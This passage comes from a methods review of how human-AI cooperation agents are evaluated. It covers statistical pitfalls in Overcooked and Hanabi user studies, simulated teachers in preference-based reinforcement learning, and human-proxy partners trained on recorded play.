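Dropouts can bias a result even when the researchers remove nobody. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) notes that online players often abandon a game once a perfect score is impossible. Averaging only the finished games would make those players look better than they are. A user study would likewise overstate performance if people quit more often with bad partners.

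### Analysing repeated games

Several games by one person are not as informative as the same number of games by different people, because a good player tends to do well in all of them. In the study by Wang and colleagues, 36 people played eight rounds with each agent, which gives 288 scores per agent. Suppose that two scores from the same person have a correlation of 0.5. The 288 scores are then worth only as much as

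288 / (1 + 7 × 0.5) = 64

independent ones. An analysis that treats all 288 as independent makes the uncertainty look less than half as large as it is. The simplest solution is to average each person's scores with each agent and then compare the averages within each person. A mixed-effects model, which estimates the differences between people separately, can use every game.

In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025), Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues probably counted many measurements from each game as if they were independent. Forty people played six rounds, each with a different method, and the researchers compared their own method with the other five. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference, and one of theirs is 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁸¹. With at most 40 scores per method,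 a t-test could give a p-value that small only if the averages were hundreds of standard deviations apart. Their method may still be better, but these p-values are not good evidence of it.

Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem because they had one score per person for each method. They compared the ratings with a paired test, which uses the difference between each person's answers about two agents. But they compared the returns with Welch's t-test, which treats the scores as if they came from separate groups of people. This loses much of the benefit of a within-participant design. With the invented scores from the previous section and 73 people, a paired test can detect a difference of about 10 points, while an unpaired test can detect only a difference of about 17 points or more. The error usually makes real differences harder to detect, rather than making chance differences look real.

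Making many comparisons raises the chance of finding a difference that is only luck. Comparing CECP with five methods on seven statements takes 35 tests. At the 5% level, one or two of them would be significant by luck even if people liked all the agents equally. Mirenzi and Admoni corrected for this with the Holm method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on. They made two comparisons for each outcome, so a p-value of about 0.003 became 0.006, while the larger one stayed at 0.018. Zhang and colleagues do not mention a correction.

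### What the Overcooked study found

CECP had a significantly higher average return than each of the other five methods. People also rated it as more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way. This is good evidence that CECP plays better with new partners of this kind in these two kitchens. Practice is unlikely to explain the result because the order was random, and a lucky seed is a less likely explanation because each method had eight agents. The lack of a correction for multiple comparisons matters more for the ratings than for the returns, which needed only five tests.

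Each person in the Overcooked study played only once with each method, so the study can't show whether people would learn to work with a worse agent, or get tired of a better one, over repeated games. Participants in the CooT study played eight rounds in a row with the same agent, and some of them described it as improving. The Overcooked study also didn't pair participants with other people, so it can't show how close CECP comes to a good human teammate.

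### When people prefer the agent that doesn't score higher

Scores and preferences agreed in that experiment, but they often measure different things. The best-known example is *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu et al., 2021). It compared SmartBot, which follows rules written by people, with Other-Play, which learned the game by reinforcement learning. Participants played a series of games with each agent without knowing which was which. Team scores did not differ significantly, but participants clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly all subjective measures, including trust and teamwork.

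*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) later included Other-Play in a comparison as an example of an agent that scores high in AI-only games but gets poor ratings from people. An agent that learns by playing with copies of itself can develop habits that work with its copies but that people don't understand. According to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021), even the best rule-based agent averaged 15 out of 25 with people, while pairs of people on a Hanabi website averaged 17.

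Finding no significant difference in score doesn't prove that two agents are equally good. Chaudhary and colleagues make this mistake when they describe their method as "statistically equivalent" to another because the p-value was 0.349. A high p-value can also mean that the study was too small to detect a difference. To show that two agents are about equally good, researchers have to decide how large a difference would matter and then show that the data rule out a difference of that size.

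Wang and colleagues found a case in which people preferred the agent with the lower score. All four agents played in the same kitchen:

| Agent | Average return | Collaboration rating | Adaptivity rating | Chosen as best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooT | 63.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 18 |
| MEP | 53.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 8 |
| BC | 51.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 5 |
| HSP | 40.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 5 |

BC, which imitates recorded play by other agents, earned about half a soup more per game than HSP, but people rated HSP higher for collaboration and adaptivity. Which measure matters more depends on the application. A warehouse operator might care most about completed orders, while people may stop using a household robot that annoys them.

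### How small an effect each study could detect

Rearranging the previous section's formula gives the smallest difference that a study with a given number of participants can reliably detect. In a within-participant study, this difference is usually expressed as *d_z*, the average difference between two systems divided by the standard deviation of that difference across people. If the differences follow a bell curve, *d_z* also determines what share of people do better with the better system, from half at a *d_z* of 0 to about 69% at 0.5.

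The table shows the smallest effect that a paired t-test would detect 80% of the time at the 5% level. The first row is a hypothetical pilot study.

| People | Study | Smallest detectable *d_z* | Share who do better with the better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Small pilot | 1.16 | 88% |
| 25 | Tung and colleagues | 0.58 | 72% |
| 36 | Wang and colleagues | 0.48 | 68% |
| 40 | Kang and colleagues; Chaudhary and colleagues | 0.45 | 68% |
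| 73 | Zhang and colleagues | 0.33 | 63% |
| 101 | Mirenzi and Admoni | 0.28 | 61% |

The values for the real studies are approximate because some studies used other tests or corrected for multiple comparisons. In the Overcooked study, each kitchen had only about half of the 73 participants, so a comparison within one kitchen had about the statistical power of a 36-person study.

More games per person can help without changing these numbers. Averaging over more games reduces the effect of luck on each person's average, so a given difference in points corresponds to a larger *d_z*. Kang and colleagues asked each of their 40 participants to play 35 one-minute games, five with each of seven methods.

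Real effects can be smaller than most of these studies could reliably detect. Mirenzi and Admoni tested whether a robot learns better if it first shows its teacher what it already knows. Choosing what to show based on the teacher's probable beliefs worked better than showing a summary of the robot's own beliefs (*d_z* = 0.24). If that is the true effect, a study of 25 people would detect it only about one time in five, and a study of eight about one time in eleven. Failing to find an effect in such a small study is therefore very weak evidence that there isn't one.

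### Authors as participants and missing baselines

A larger sample doesn't remove the bias that comes from recruiting people close to the project. Researchers who need players quickly may ask their colleagues or play themselves. Someone who has watched an agent train for weeks knows whether it tends to go clockwise, and will avoid bumping into it. Hiding the agent's name doesn't solve this, because they may recognise how it moves. Colleagues may know less about the agent, but they often know which result their friends are hoping for. They can help find bugs and confusing instructions in a pilot, but their scores shouldn't count towards the final result.

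Another common weakness is testing some competing methods only in simulation. A study with people can include only a few systems, so researchers often drop the ones that seem least promising. Zhang and colleagues tested an ordinary self-play agent with other agents and with a program trained to imitate human players, but not with people. To keep sessions short, Wang and colleagues left out three methods that, like CooT, are designed to adapt to a partner over several games, so their human study can't show whether CooT adapts to people better than those methods do.

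Dropping methods in this way is safe only if simulations predict how the methods will do with people. Wang and colleagues tested four agents with people. With simulated partners in the same kitchen, HSP had the highest average return of the four at 41.1, followed by MEP at 40.3, CooT at 38.3 and BC at 26.2. With people, CooT came first and HSP came last. The top three scores in simulation were too close for their order to mean much, but BC was far behind. A team that kept only the top three would have dropped BC, even though it scored higher with people than HSP did.

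## Can simulated teachers replace people who give feedback?

A simulated teacher is a program that gives a learning system the feedback a person would otherwise give. Researchers use them for most experiments in preference-based reinforcement learning, which learns a reward function from judgments of which of two behaviours is better. Simulated teachers are useful for finding faults in a method and measuring how a particular kind of error affects it. There is much less evidence that they predict how well a system will learn from people, or which of two similar methods would do better with human teachers.

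### Learning a reward from choices

Preference-based learning suits tasks in which good behaviour is easier to recognise than to define. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts in its environment, and the software records what it does.
2. The software shows the teacher two short clips from the recordings. The teacher picks the better one or calls them equal, then does the same for many other pairs.
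3. The software fits a reward function, usually a neural network, to all the choices so far.
4. The agent trains on the learned reward. Its behaviour changes, which provides new clips for the next round.

The third step uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into the probability of winning a comparison. Let R_A be the sum of the predicted rewards over clip A, and R_B the sum over clip B. Then

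P(teacher picks A) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)).

If R_A is 2 and R_B is 1, the model predicts a 73% chance that the teacher picks A. The loss, which measures how badly the prediction fits the answer, is −ln 0.73 = 0.31 if the teacher picks A and −ln 0.27 = 1.31 if the teacher picks B. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average loss, which raises the predicted reward for whatever tends to appear in the chosen clips. A tie counts as half a choice for each clip, so it pushes the two sums closer together.

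The formula depends only on the difference between R_A and R_B, so if the clips are equally long, adding 5 to the reward of every step changes none of the predictions. Researchers can therefore use the learned reward to compare behaviours, but its absolute values mean nothing. A high return on it does not show that the agent is doing the task well, so researchers need another way to grade the finished policy.

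### Why a perfect teacher is convenient

Researchers usually simulate a teacher by choosing a task that already has a reward function and hiding that function from the agent. A perfect simulated teacher adds up the true reward in each of two clips and picks the clip with the higher total. It answers instantly, and researchers can use the same hidden reward to grade the policy afterwards.

Simulated teachers save a lot of time. Suppose each training run needs 1,000 choices between clips and a person takes ten seconds over each. One run then takes nearly three hours of someone's time, and comparing two methods on three tasks with ten seeds takes 60 runs, or about 167 hours. If the researcher then changes a setting, the old choices are of limited use because the new version of the agent will behave differently and produce different clips.

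### Simulated teachers that make mistakes

People are not perfect teachers, so Lee, Smith and colleagues, in *B-Pref* (2021), built a benchmark around imperfect ones. It has four simulated tasks, two in which robots walk and two in which robot arms handle objects. The teachers follow a modified version of the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(teacher picks A) = exp(βS_A) / (exp(βS_A) + exp(βS_B)).

S_A and S_B are weighted sums of the true rewards in the two clips. In a clip of H steps, the reward at step t has the weight γ^(H−t), so the end of the clip counts most if γ is below 1. β sets how reliably the teacher picks the better clip, from random answers at β = 0 to perfect ones at infinite β. If S_A is 12 and S_B is 11, the teacher picks A 52% of the time with β = 0.1, 73% with β = 1 and 99% with β = 5.

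The benchmark has one perfect teacher and five others that each differ from it in one way:

| Teacher | Difference | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | None | Always picks the clip with the higher total |
| Stoc | β = 1 | Chooses partly at random, and errs most often on close pairs |
| Mistake | 10% error rate | Reverses one answer in ten, however obvious the pair |
| Skip | Minimum total | Gives no answer if both clips are poor |
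| Equal | Minimum difference | Calls a tie if the totals are close |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Gives a reward ten steps before the end about a third of the weight of the last one |

Lee and colleagues score a method by its normalised return, its average return divided by that of an agent trained directly on the true reward. They report the interquartile mean of ten runs and compare scores across teachers to see how well a method tolerates each flaw.

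PEBBLE did better than PrefPPO on most of the tasks, but both methods often did badly with the Mistake and Stoc teachers. On a difficult task with a four-legged robot, the Skip and Equal teachers were more helpful than the perfect one, apparently because forcing a choice between two equally good clips adds little useful information. Researchers can also use the benchmark to test a method's design. On the same task, asking about the pairs for which the reward model's predictions were least certain worked better than asking about random pairs. That comparison used up to 2,000 answers per run and ten runs for each way of choosing pairs, which would have been very expensive with people.

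The weakness of this approach is that researchers choose the flaws and their sizes. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the size can matter. Its method starts with a rough guess at the reward and uses preferences to learn a correction. In a task where a simulated robot had to press a button, the method started from a simple hand-written guess and succeeded 99% of the time when the teacher gave 10% wrong answers, while an older method succeeded 16% of the time. With 15% wrong answers, the success rates fell to 46% and 2%. Testing only with the 10% teacher would have made the new method look almost unaffected by wrong answers.

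### Measuring how people teach

Researchers can test a range of simulated teachers instead of relying on a single guess about how people give feedback. *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) proposes three phases: build a model of the user, connect it to the agent, and run the experiment repeatedly while varying the user's characteristics. These include how accurate the user is, how often and how quickly they respond, how much they know, and whether they prefer to give praise or criticism.

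Bignold and colleagues tested simulated users with Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car has to roll back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb one. The simulated user gave a reward of +1 when the car accelerated in the direction it was already moving and −1 when it did the opposite. They created 36 users by varying accuracy and availability from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points, and ran 100 agents with each. A small amount of mostly accurate advice sped up learning a lot, and further advice helped less and less. Performance fell most sharply when accuracy dropped to 40%, because advice that is less than 50% accurate teaches the agent to do the wrong thing. With accuracy *p*, a good action gets an average reward of *p* − (1 − *p*), which is +0.2 at 60% but −0.2 at 40%.

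No people took part, so the experiment shows what a given level of accuracy would do, but not how accurate people are. Huang, Aronson and Short (2024), in *Modeling Variation in Human Feedback with User Inputs*, collected some of the missing measurements, noting that 13 of the 18 robot-learning papers they reviewed used simulated teachers. They asked 22 people to watch a robot arm try to lower a plastic cup over a small round robot. Participants pressed one button to approve of an action and another to disapprove. Huang and colleagues described each person's feedback with five numbers:

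| Characteristic | Meaning | Perfect teacher | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Share of actions that get feedback | Every action | About half of them left some actions without feedback |
| Delay | Time from the start of an action to the feedback | None | All took some time |
| Strictness | How good an action must be to earn approval | Only the best action | Mostly 50% to 70% |
| Bias | Whether approval is more common than good actions | No bias | 90% were slightly positive |
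| Accuracy | Share of actions that get correct feedback | 100% | Lower, with wide variation |

Accuracy here counts silence as a failure, so someone who comments on 60 of 100 actions and is always right scores 60%. In Mountain Car, accuracy covers only the advice the user gives, so the same person would score 100%. A researcher who put the 60% into the Mountain Car program would simulate a much worse teacher than the real one.

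Asking people to describe their own teaching doesn't reliably measure it either. The 22 participants used sliders to make a simulated teacher behave as they had. Their settings for bias matched their actual behaviour fairly well, with a correlation of 0.63, but the correlations for delay, strictness and accuracy were not statistically significant. Eight participants thought they were at least 99% accurate.

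The differences can affect learning. In a separate simulation of a taxi driver, Huang and colleagues changed one characteristic at a time. Less frequent, slower or less accurate feedback delayed learning, and a very lenient teacher prevented it. Bias made little difference except when the teacher never criticised anything. Huang and colleagues did not test whether a simulated teacher with one person's five numbers predicts how well an agent learns from that person. The numbers also stay fixed, although one participant described tolerating mistakes at first and becoming stricter as the robot improved. The people who trained the virtual dog changed their standards in a similar way.

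### When people teach better

People can sometimes train an agent better than a seemingly perfect simulated teacher can, so the simulated teacher's results aren't a reliable upper limit on what people could achieve. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues expected their simulated teacher to do better than people at training an agent to play Pac-Man, but it did worse. They showed 26 people recorded games and asked them to mark each move as correct or bad. The simulated teacher judged the same moves by comparing them with a policy that always won. An agent then learned the game with the help of each set of judgments.

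| Teacher | Average score, first board | Average score, second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated | 444 | 372 |
| People | 462 | 413 |

The simulated teacher knew only one way to win and criticised good moves that belonged to other strategies, while people could approve of several strategies. The averages for people come from 780 training runs, 30 for each person, and runs that used the same person's feedback are not independent. But even if all the variation came from differences between people, the margins of error would be about 6 points on the first board and 23 on the second, both smaller than people's lead over the simulated teacher.

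Instructions mattered as much as the type of teacher. Cederborg and colleagues later told half the participants that Pac-Man would take silence as approval. With these participants' new feedback, the agent scored 447 and 371, about the same as with the simulated teacher.

### A crowd and a perfect teacher on the same tasks

*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) compared people with a perfect simulated teacher on three tasks, in which a simulated two-legged figure had to stand, walk or run. The agent first explored for 10,000 steps without information about the task. It then received ten rounds of feedback, one every 20,000 steps. In each round, 50 people compared each of 200 pairs of clips, and the majority vote became the label. They could also call a tie or answer that they couldn't tell. The researchers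 dropped pairs for which "cannot tell" won, at most 27 in a round, and used 100 of the rest to update the reward. After the last round, at step 190,000, the agent trained without further feedback until step 500,000.

The table shows normalised returns, averaged over each part of training:

| Task | People, up to step 190,000 | Simulated, up to step 190,000 | People, after step 190,000 | Simulated, after step 190,000 |
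|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Simulated and human teachers gave almost the same results while feedback continued. After feedback stopped, agents with the simulated teacher did better on all three tasks. The difference was largest for standing, where the agent that had learned from people hardly improved.

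Metcalf and colleagues think people struggle to compare clips once both are close to the target behaviour. A formula can detect small differences that people miss, so the reward learned from it stays useful as the agent tries new and better movements. Some of their other results don't fit this explanation well. People agreed with each other more in later rounds, which suggests the choices were getting easier. On the standing task, they also agreed slightly more with the simulated teacher towards the end, even though this task had the largest gap.

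Another possibility is that people had a different idea of the task. The reward function that produced the simulated labels also graded all the policies, which favours the simulated teacher. The figure that people taught to walk, for example, sometimes had both feet off the ground, so it was running. Some of the behaviour people taught may have been better by their own standards than its score suggests. Asking people to rate the finished policies would help distinguish these explanations.

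#### The first round of feedback

The first round gives the fairest comparison of the labels themselves, because people and the simulated teacher judged the same clips. After 20,000 steps of training on these labels, human feedback scored higher on all three tasks, with 0.66 against 0.54 for standing, 0.87 against 0.69 for walking, and 1.01 against 0.96 for running, even though the crowd's label matched the simulated one for only 71%, 75% and 58% of pairs. People often called ties, while the simulated teacher never did, and Metcalf and colleagues suggest that these weaker preferences helped. This fits the success of the Equal teacher in B-Pref.

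A random error rate is a poor model of human disagreement. People disagreed with the true reward on 25% to 42% of pairs and still taught well, while 15% random errors ruined the older method in the button task. The tasks and methods differed, but a plausible reason for the contrast is that a tie between two similar clips does little harm, while a random error can reverse an obvious choice.

For standing and walking, training on the 100 pairs with the most agreement among people gave lower scores than training on 100 random pairs. Researchers who keep only the clearest answers may therefore discard useful information.

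#### How many experiments with people?

Metcalf and colleagues report averages over ten seeds, but these are not ten independent experiments with people. After each round, they made ten data sets by drawing 100 pairs for each from the same 200. All ten data sets therefore depend on the same votes, and any two share at least half of their pairs on average.

The result for each task probably comes from a single run with people, although the paper does not state how many times the crowd labelled a full training run. The 2,033 participants gave an average of 138 answers each, or about 280,000 in total. One run on each of the three tasks needs up to 3 × 10 × 200 × 50 = 300,000 answers, and ten runs on each would need up to 3 million.

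This makes the gap after the last round less certain than it looks. The human scores there have a standard deviation of only 0.03, but that mostly reflects which labels the researchers happened to draw, not how much the result would change with a different crowd or different early exploration. Reinforcement learning results often vary strongly between seeds, so even a gap of 0.35 could be partly luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for the whole pattern, though, because the gap runs in the same direction on all three tasks.

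The study also used the majority vote of 50 people, which is much steadier than the answers of one person teaching a robot at home. It tested only one learning method, so it can't show whether simulated teachers rank competing methods correctly.

### Comparisons of two methods

In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) compared their new method, R4, with an older one. Both methods use ratings of single clips instead of choices between pairs. R4 learns a reward that puts the clips in the same order as the ratings. Of the eight participants, seven rated clips of a simulated arm reaching for a target, and six rated clips of a one-legged hopping robot. For each task, the researchers used 100 of each person's ratings to train five reward functions with each method.

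With human ratings, R4 did significantly better than the older method on both tasks, with an average return of 1,410 against 724 on the hopping task. It had also done better on the reaching task with simulated ratings, so both kinds of ratings ranked the two methods the same way on that task. R4 did better on the reaching task with simulated ratings than with human ones. Kharyal and colleagues describe the gap as small, but they don't give a figure for it or make the same comparison for hopping.

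This seems to conflict with the large gap that Metcalf and colleagues found for standing, but the two experiments selected clips differently. Kharyal and colleagues collected ratings on a fixed set of clips from an agent that had trained on the true reward, so the clips included good behaviour from the start. In the crowd experiment, the agent's progress determined which clips people saw, and an error in one round could affect all the later ones. Kharyal and colleagues' participants were also unusually knowledgeable. Seven of the eight had expertise in computing, including three in reinforcement learning.

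R4's mathematics suggests why it can tolerate inconsistent raters. If a clip's rating varies, the loss is smallest when the predicted rank equals the average rating, so random variation does no lasting harm as long as better clips get higher ratings on average. But collecting more ratings from people who share a bias doesn't remove it. If most people prefer a fast, jerky movement to a slow one that earns more true reward, the method will learn their preference.

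Cao and colleagues also tested their method with people. Five volunteers answered 400 questions about a simulated robot opening a window, and the method learned faster than PEBBLE, as it had with simulated teachers on other tasks. However, the screen showed each clip's total reward above the video. The researchers intended this only as a rough guide, but volunteers could have picked the clip with the higher number each time, as a perfect simulated teacher does, so the result is weak evidence about human judgment.

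### Which uses the evidence supports

Simulated teachers are a sensible choice for early development. A method that can't learn from thousands of correct answers probably has a fault, and a simulated teacher can reveal it with very little effort. The teacher should accept every good solution, though, or it may penalise a method for finding a different one, as in Pac-Man. Using simulated teachers for stress tests is also well supported, because a program can change one characteristic while keeping everything else the same, which no group of people can do. These tests are more informative if they cover more than one value of each characteristic, within a range measured in people.

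The evidence does not support using a simulated teacher's score to predict performance with people. In these studies, results with simulated people were sometimes higher and sometimes lower than results with real people, and this simulation gap changed during training. In the crowd experiment, a pilot that ended with the last round of feedback would have missed the later drop.

Some problems with human feedback don't appear in these simulations. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* (2023), list fatigue, distraction, misunderstandings of the task and uneven response times, among others. In one early project, a person who departed from the usual feedback schedule disrupted the training. People may also disagree about what counts as good. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a language-model study in which the researchers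 agreed with their paid labellers on only 46% of summaries, and with each other on about 60% of a small set of labelling tasks. A simulated teacher with one fixed reward can't represent this disagreement.

When comparing methods, whether the simulation gap is the same for each method matters more than how large it is. Suppose method A scores 0.90 with a simulated teacher and method B scores 0.85. If both score 0.15 lower with people, A is still better. But if A scores 0.20 lower and B only 0.05 lower, B is better. The R4 study and the window study each found that the method that won with simulated teachers also won with people. But in both studies, the researchers compared their own method with an older one that it clearly beat, so neither shows whether simulated teachers can distinguish between methods that perform similarly.

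Testing this directly would be expensive but possible. A run like those in the crowd experiment needs 1,000 answers if each pair gets one answer instead of 50. At that rate, the 280,000 answers Metcalf and colleagues collected would have been enough to compare nine methods on all three tasks, with ten independent runs of each method on each task. The labels would have been noisier but more like the feedback of a single user.

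## Can recorded human play replace live human partners?

A human proxy is a policy trained on recorded human play that replaces a human partner in tests. Proxies are good for exposing agents that cooperate only with copies of themselves, and they can play thousands of games at little cost. They are less reliable for ranking agents that all play fairly well, and the rankings from the largest benchmark built on them were not checked with live players.

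### Private conventions

An agent can learn a two-player game without people by playing with copies of itself, which is called self-play. This has worked very well in competitive games such as Go, where an opponent's mistake only helps the agent, but in a cooperative game a partner's mistake hurts both players. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example in which an agent makes a move that leads to 8 points if its partner responds perfectly, but the partner responds differently and both get 1.

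Copies of one agent can also settle on signals that nobody else understands. In Hanabi, some agents learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was safe to play. The choice of colours is arbitrary, so another training run may settle on different ones. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) reports that self-play agents averaged 24.53 points out of 25 with their own copies, but only 15.63 with agents trained the same way from different seeds.

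Overcooked agents also develop habits that their human partners don't share. In one kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents that Carroll and colleagues trained used only the top pot. When a person filled the bottom pot instead, the agent kept waiting for soup and never got any.

### The first Overcooked proxies

To measure this problem without recruiting people for every test, Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing in five kitchens. After removing incomplete and very low-scoring games, they had 12 to 17 games per kitchen. They then used behaviour cloning, which trains a neural network to predict the move a person made in each recorded situation. They used half of the games to build a practice partner for training agents and the other half to build the proxy for testing them, so that agents would not be tested with the same partner they had practised with.

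The proxies were crude. They sometimes got stuck walking into each other, so the researchers made them take a random action after three steps in the same place. In the two kitchens that needed the most planning, they also scored well below the average person.

Self-play agents did far worse with the proxy than with themselves, while agents trained with the cloned partner did much better. Carroll and colleagues then tested three types of agent with 60 people, each of whom played with only one type. The agent trained with the clone scored higher than both alternatives in three kitchens and about the same as the better alternative in the other two. The overall difference was statistically significant, although the test apparently treated each person's five games as independent.

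The advantage was smaller with people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned to work around the self-play agents, which the proxy couldn't do. For example, a person might learn to keep out of the way of an agent that always took the same route to deliver a soup, while the proxy would keep colliding with it.

Zhang and colleagues count more than 700 papers that use Overcooked to study cooperation with new partners, and they still trained the proxies in their own 2026 study on these few recorded games from 2019.

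### Copying people and then refining the copy

A policy cloned from recorded play is weakest in situations that the recordings don't cover. One odd move can lead to an unfamiliar position, where the next move is likely to be worse. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this for Hanabi with much more data and a second stage of training.

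They collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live. Under their rules, a team that makes three mistakes scores zero. Even with this much data, cloned policies playing with copies of themselves scored zero in 11% to 18% of two-player games and 66% to 76% of three-player games.

In the second stage, the clone improves by self-play, but with a penalty for departing from the human style. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

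L = (1 − λ) × L_IPPO + λ × D_KL(π_BC ‖ π_HP).

Here π_BC is the original clone, which stays fixed, and π_HP is the proxy in training. L_IPPO is the loss from independent proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning method. It favours moves that lead to higher scores than expected and limits how much the policy can change in one update. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between scoring well and playing like the clone.

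D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the proxy's move probabilities are from the clone's. For each move, it multiplies the clone's probability by the logarithm of the clone's probability divided by the proxy's, then adds up the results. Suppose that in one position the clone gives a hint 60% of the time, plays a card 30% of the time and discards 10% of the time. The divergence is 0.02 if the proxy's probabilities for those moves are 50%, 40% and 10%, and 0.78 if they are 10%, 80% and 10%. The divergence grows without limit as the proxy's probability of making one of the clone's common moves approaches zero, so the penalty is especially good at preserving common human moves.

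Dizdarević and colleagues trained two proxies for two-player games, with λ at 0.3 and 0.2, and two for three-player games, with λ at 0.1 and 0.15. All four scored zero in fewer than 1% of games with copies of themselves. When the researchers set λ to 0, the new agents quickly lost the clone's skills and cooperated badly with the proxies, so self-play alone did not preserve the human style.

### The Hanabi challenge

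The resulting benchmark lets other researchers test their agents with the same proxy partners. Dizdarević and colleagues released 3,079 of the games, 1,858 with two players and 1,221 with three, and kept the rest private. The proxies are also private and run on a server. Researchers must register an evaluation in advance to receive a key for a single run of 1,000 games, which makes it hard to keep adjusting an agent until it suits these particular partners. An optional second task is to predict people's moves in unreleased games.

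The table shows the average scores of the first entries:

| Method | Approach | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | Self-play that limits what agents read into each other's past moves | 21.04 | Not tested |
| BR-BC | Practice with a clone of human players | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| FCP | Practice with 36 self-play agents and their earlier versions | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | Self-play that discourages arbitrary conventions | 13.91 | 12.87 |
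| HDR-IPPO | The proxies' own recipe, with the released games only | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| IPPO | Ordinary self-play | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with conventions | Language model with a written guide to the players' conventions | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Language model without the guide | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| BC | Cloning of the released games | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| Proxies playing together | For comparison | 22.76 | 20.86 |

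The best two-player entry used no human data. BR-BC reached 22.59 when it practiced with a clone trained on the full private data set, so more recordings help. But the proxies come from the same recordings, and part of that gain may come from familiarity with those recordings rather than with people.

Some of the differences are too small to interpret. The language model played only 100 games per entry, which can leave a standard error of more than a point, so the top three in the three-player column could be in any order. The language-model results are also dated. Chirra and colleagues had newer models write programs that play the game and used these programs to guide self-play. This combination scored higher with the proxies than any other method they compared.

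Playing 1,000 games removes most of the luck of the cards, but there are only two proxies for each number of players. This is like a user study that recruits two people and has them play for weeks.

### Do the proxies play like people?

Dizdarević and colleagues checked this first by pairing the refined proxies with the original clones. They played well together, which suggests that the proxies still followed the same conventions. In games left out of training, the two-player proxies' most likely move matched the human move 63% of the time. The clones did 3 to 8 percentage points better, so refinement reduced accuracy somewhat. The human move was among the proxies' top four 95% of the time, which is relevant because several moves are often reasonable in Hanabi.

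The third check compared the proxies with human players on two measures. The first was how much players knew about the cards they played, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two-player proxies averaged 0.43 and 0.44, and the human games averaged 0.44. The second was how often players gave a hint when they could. These proxies did so 45% and 48% of the time, and people did so 47% of the time.

This is good evidence that the proxies resemble people playing with others from the same website. It is much weaker evidence of how those people would respond to a strange artificial partner, because the recordings contain no such games. Two policies could choose the same action in almost every recorded position and still react differently to a hint that no experienced player would give. Dizdarević and colleagues acknowledge that the "ultimate validation" requires games between people and AI agents, and leave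 it to future work.

Richer forms of imitation still have this problem if researchers test them in the same way. *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026) introduces MIMIC, an imitation method that also models people's inner speech. In one Overcooked kitchen, MIMIC earned 151.8 points, against 115.8 for ordinary behaviour cloning. However, the partners in that test were human proxies, so the higher score doesn't show that MIMIC is a better substitute for a person.

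### Whose play do the records represent?

All the games behind the Hanabi proxies follow the H-Group conventions, a set of strategies that players on hanab.live have written down and teach each other. Dizdarević and colleagues argue that this still leaves plenty of variety, because players know different parts of the system and combine them in different ways. Their argument is a fair reply to the concern that everyone on the site plays alike, but it doesn't apply to people who have never learned these conventions, such as a family playing at home.

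The records also leave out many bad games. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) compares the released two-player games with a separate collection from the same website. The released games include no score below 13 and no game lost through mistakes. Their average score is 23.45, compared with 18.52 in the other collection. The full private set has a lower minimum but also has no zero scores, and its two-player average is 23.09. Misunderstandings between partners are probably most common in failed games, so proxies trained without those games may be unusually reliable teammates.

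An agent's score can change greatly with its partner, even when both partners follow H-Group conventions. Chirra and colleagues tested agents with the Hanabi proxies and with Will-Hanabi, a bot written by members of the playing community. Off-belief learning, which topped the original two-player ranking, averaged 19.70 with the proxies but only 5.19 with the bot. The bot may be less forgiving than a person, so the low score doesn't prove that off-belief learning would fail with people. But the gap does show that its score depends heavily on which "human-like" partner it plays with.

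### Partners who learn

Unlike the original Overcooked proxies, the Hanabi proxies have a memory, so an unexpected move by the partner can affect all their later choices in that game. Dizdarević and colleagues expect this to help the proxies recognise a partner with different conventions, although the training games gave them little practice at it. Their networks don't change during testing, so they don't learn from one game to the next.

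People learn from one game to the next. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) describes two Overcooked studies run with new software for online experiments. Pairs of people improved over successive games as they worked out a shared strategy. People with an artificial partner made a growing share of the deliveries, but the team's score stayed about the same, so the score alone would not have shown this change.

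The missing adaptation is hard to correct for because it can raise or lower a score. People who learn an agent's habits can succeed with it where a fixed proxy would fail. But adaptation can also hurt performance if both partners wait to see what the other will do, as happened with the simulated adaptive cooks in *NestRL*. Fixed proxies are especially unsuitable for testing agents that are meant to improve with the same person over several games.

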